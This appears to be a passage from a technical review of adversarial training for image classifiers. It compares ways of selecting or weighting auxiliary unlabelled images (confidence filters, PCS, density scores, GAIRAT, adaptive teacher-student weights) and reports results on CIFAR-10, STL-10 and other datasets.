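A confidence filter drops uncertain images and PCS prioritizes them, but both can be right because a classifier may be uncertain for different reasons. The image may be a hard example of a real class, such as a cat that looks like a dog, and the network should learn from it. Or it may be irrelevant, such as a photograph of a kitchen when none of the classes fit, and any pseudo-label for it would be meaningless.

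Whether low-confidence images are mostly irrelevant or mostly hard examples depends on the pool. In the BiaMAT experiment with ImageNet, judging by the pass rates, between 84 and 98% of the images below the confidence threshold belonged to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, so PCS would select mostly irrelevant images from that pool. In Ghosh's CIFAR-10 pool, an estimated 90 to 95% of the images were relevant, so a low-confidence image was much more likely to be a hard example.

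That experiment applied the two rules in sequence, because the boundary selectors favoured images of uncertain class from a pool already filtered for relevance. A photograph can pass both tests if, for example, it clearly shows an animal but not which kind.

An example with invented numbers shows how a single score fails to distinguish the two kinds of image. Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs turns each image into two numbers, u and v, with the cat centre at (−3, 0) and the dog centre at (3, 0). The raw score is −u for cat and u for dog, so the probability of cat is 1/(1 + e^(2u)), which does not depend on v.

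| Image | (u, v) | Confidence | Δd | Distance to nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typical cat | (−3, 0.5) | 0.998 | 5.52 | 0.50 |
| cat that looks like a dog | (−0.1, 0.5) | 0.550 | 0.20 | 2.94 |
| kitchen | (−0.1, 10) | 0.550 | 0.06 | 10.41 |
| sofa | (−3, 10) | 0.998 | 1.66 | 10.00 |

The hard cat image and the kitchen image have the same confidence, so no confidence threshold can separate them. A filter at 0.8 drops both and keeps the sofa image. PCS ranks both first, while LCS-KM ranks the kitchen ahead of the cat because an image's distances to the two centres become more alike as it moves away from both.

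The distance to the nearest centre provides the missing information. A limit of 5 on this distance would remove the kitchen and the sofa, and either confidence or Δd would then rank the hard cat first. LCS-KM already computes this distance but uses only the difference between distances. LCS-GMM similarly discards the density, which is the sum in the denominator of its probabilities and measures how common similar images are. If both Gaussians have a standard deviation of 2 in each direction, the cat and the kitchen get identical probabilities, but the density is about 260,000 times lower for the kitchen.

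With a mixed pool, the cluster centres should come from the primary dataset. Ghosh and colleagues cluster the pool itself for LCS-KM, so a pool with many kitchen images could produce a kitchen cluster, and those images would then be close to its centre. Their guided generator already uses clusters from the labelled images. They did not test a distance limit in either version.

Research on uncertainty makes the same distinction. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) separates aleatoric uncertainty, which arises where classes overlap, from epistemic uncertainty, which arises far from the training data. The usual softmax output layer can learn to express aleatoric uncertainty, but on its own it does not become less confident far from the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) found that the spread of predicted probabilities overlapped strongly between ambiguous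 images of the known classes and images from elsewhere. It proposes the density of the network's internal features as a second score.

Density works only if the network keeps unfamiliar images apart from familiar ones, which ordinary training does not guarantee. In two older network designs, density correctly separated the two kinds of image in only about 71% and 89% of pairs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* addresses this with a residual network that limits how far each layer can stretch its input. A strict density cutoff could also remove useful images, such as a cat in an unusual pose.

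The problem also occurs in active learning, where a model chooses which images people should label. *Meta-Query-Net* (2022) calls it the "purity-informativeness dilemma" because choosing the most informative images may bring in many unrelated ones, while avoiding unrelated images may leave the model with little to learn. Its method learns how to balance purity and informativeness as training proceeds.

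### Weighting images by how easily an attack succeeds

A weight avoids the need for a cut-off, since every image stays in the training set and counts for more or less. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), which Jingfeng Zhang, Jianing Zhu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, bases the weight on the attack that adversarial training runs anyway. Let κ be the number of PGD steps for which the network still gives the correct answer, out of a maximum of K. An image near a boundary has a small κ. Its weight is

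$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

GAIRAT then rescales the weights so that they average 1 within each batch and multiplies each image's adversarial loss by its weight. A very large λ gives every image the same weight, which makes GAIRAT equivalent to plain adversarial training.

With λ at 0 and K at 10, the formula is close to a cut-off. The weight before rescaling is 0.98 for an image that fails after three steps, 0.50 after five and 0.02 after seven. An image that withstands all ten gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of one the network gets wrong from the start. Because κ means little while the network is still poor, the group's main experiments used equal weights for the first 60 of 120 epochs.

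On CIFAR-10 without extra data, GAIRAT raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.92% to 85.75%. But Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues note that a smaller network's accuracy under the CW attack was around 40% with or without GAIRAT's weights.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, showed that the gain under PGD was misleading. Like Croce and Hein, they rescaled the network's raw scores while computing the attack, using a factor of ten. This lowered GAIRAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD at the end of training from 53.76% to 43.89%. For plain adversarial training, accuracy was 46.73% under the strongest attack, which was the unscaled one, so by this test the weights made the network almost three points less robust.

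They attribute this to gradient masking, which Athalye and colleagues had found in earlier defences. Running PGD for more steps did not reveal it. The effect that may have inflated OAT's results under PGD could also contribute, since scaling up the scores directs the attack at the strongest wrong class. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) repeated the scaling attack and found that accuracy also tended to fall for MAIL, another reweighting method.

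The weights may be too extreme. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) suggests that earlier methods fail under strong attacks because they almost ignore the images that resist attack. Its weighting gives these images more influence, and it beat GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 by 9.6 points under AutoAttack and 11.1 under CW. Ghosh and colleagues mixed random images into their selections for a similar reason.

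None of these studies tested GAIRAT on mismatched auxiliary data, and the rule would probably handle such data badly. If an image of a kitchen has the pseudo-label "frog", the network may not predict "frog" even before the attack. Then κ is 0 and the image gets the highest possible weight. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues mention that outliers far on the wrong side of a boundary could be discarded, but say they "do not consider outliers" and give all misclassified images large weights.

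Their one experiment with extra data used the same preselected 500,000 web images as Ghosh's, and a different formula:

$$L(f(x), y) + c\,\big[\omega\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{PGD}} + (1-\omega)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{CW}}\big]$$

Here c is a constant, and the two KL terms measure how much a PGD attack and a CW attack change the prediction. The weights in the bracket add up to 1, so ω changes the balance between the two attacks for each image but cannot give one image more weight than another. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for robust self-training, a difference of eleven test images.

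### Adaptive weights when labels are scarce

Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization*, weight unlabelled images with the help of a second network, the teacher. They train the teacher without attacks on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, using FixMatch, a method that learns only from pseudo-labels with confidence above a threshold, here 0.95. The final network, the student, learns to match the teacher's probabilities on clean images. It also has a TRADES penalty for changing its prediction under attack, and each unlabelled image's penalty has the weight

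$$w(x) = b\sum_{c} p_T(c\mid x)\,p(c\mid x) + (1-b)\Big(1 - \sum_{c} p_T(c\mid x)\,p(c\mid x')\Big)$$

where p_T gives the teacher's probabilities, p the student's, x′ is the attacked image and b a constant between 0 and 1. The first sum, A, measures how well the student agrees with the teacher on the clean image. The second, A′, measures the same agreement after the attack. The group sets b to 1/2, and the formula then simplifies to

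$$w(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + A - A')$$

so the weight depends on how much agreement the attack destroys.

Suppose the teacher and the student both give a clean image 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, so A is 0.82. If the attack changes the student's probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, A′ is 0.26 and the weight is 0.78. If it changes them only to 0.8 and 0.2, the weight is 0.54. If the teacher instead gives cat and dog 0.5 each, and the student considers only these two classes, A and A′ are both 0.5 and the weight is 0.5 whatever the attack does. The method therefore favours images on which the teacher is confident but the student is still vulnerable to attack, whereas PCS favours images that are unclear even before an attack.

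An irrelevant image also gets a weight of exactly 0.5 if the teacher gives every class the same probability. This is safer than GAIRAT's maximum weight, but the image still counts about as much as an ordinary one that resists attack. The weighting does not help if the teacher is confident about an irrelevant image, such as the sofa in the earlier example.

To test the weight by itself, Yang and colleagues compared it with a fixed weight of 1:

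| Dataset | Labelled images | Fixed weight, AutoAttack (%) | Adaptive weight, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 43.93 | 50.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 14.43 | 16.77 |
| SVHN | 100 | 45.08 | 48.69 |
| STL-10 | 1,000 | 63.41 | 72.51 |

These are averages of three runs, with standard errors below one point. Some of the gain may come from a weaker penalty overall, because the adaptive weight is always below 1 and the group used the same constant in front of the penalty for both versions on CIFAR-100 and STL-10. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the group varied that constant, and the adaptive version did better at every value tried.

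With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the full method reached 51.72%, the same as TRADES with all 50,000 labels and five points more than robust self-training with 4,000. Giving robust self-training a FixMatch teacher raised it from 46.69% to 49.32%, so about half of that lead comes from the better teacher. When all the images had labels, the adaptive weight added only 0.25 points to TRADES under AutoAttack, though it raised clean accuracy from 83.90% to 87.01%.

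The same comparison includes MART, an older method that uses confidence directly by multiplying the penalty by one minus the probability of the correct label. With all labels on CIFAR-10, MART beat TRADES by 2.82 points under 20-step PGD but was 0.66 points worse under AutoAttack. As with GAIRAT, the gain from favouring difficult images disappeared under the stronger attack.

For three of the four datasets, the unlabelled images were the rest of the training set, so they matched the task. STL-10 may be the exception. It has ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 500 labelled training images each. Stanford says its 100,000 unlabelled images come from a "similar but different distribution". The description in git-disl's *stl10 datset* mentions bears, rabbits, trains and buses, none of which belong to the ten classes.

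Yang and colleagues do not say whether they used those 100,000 images. Their teacher's accuracy suggests that they did. It rose from 56.60% with labelled images alone to 92.46%, which would be a very large gain from only 4,000 more images. If they did, the adaptive weight's biggest improvement, 9.1 points, came on the only pool that was partly mismatched. But the experiment does not separate the effect of the bears and buses from that of the relevant images, so the improvement could come entirely from better use of the relevant ones.
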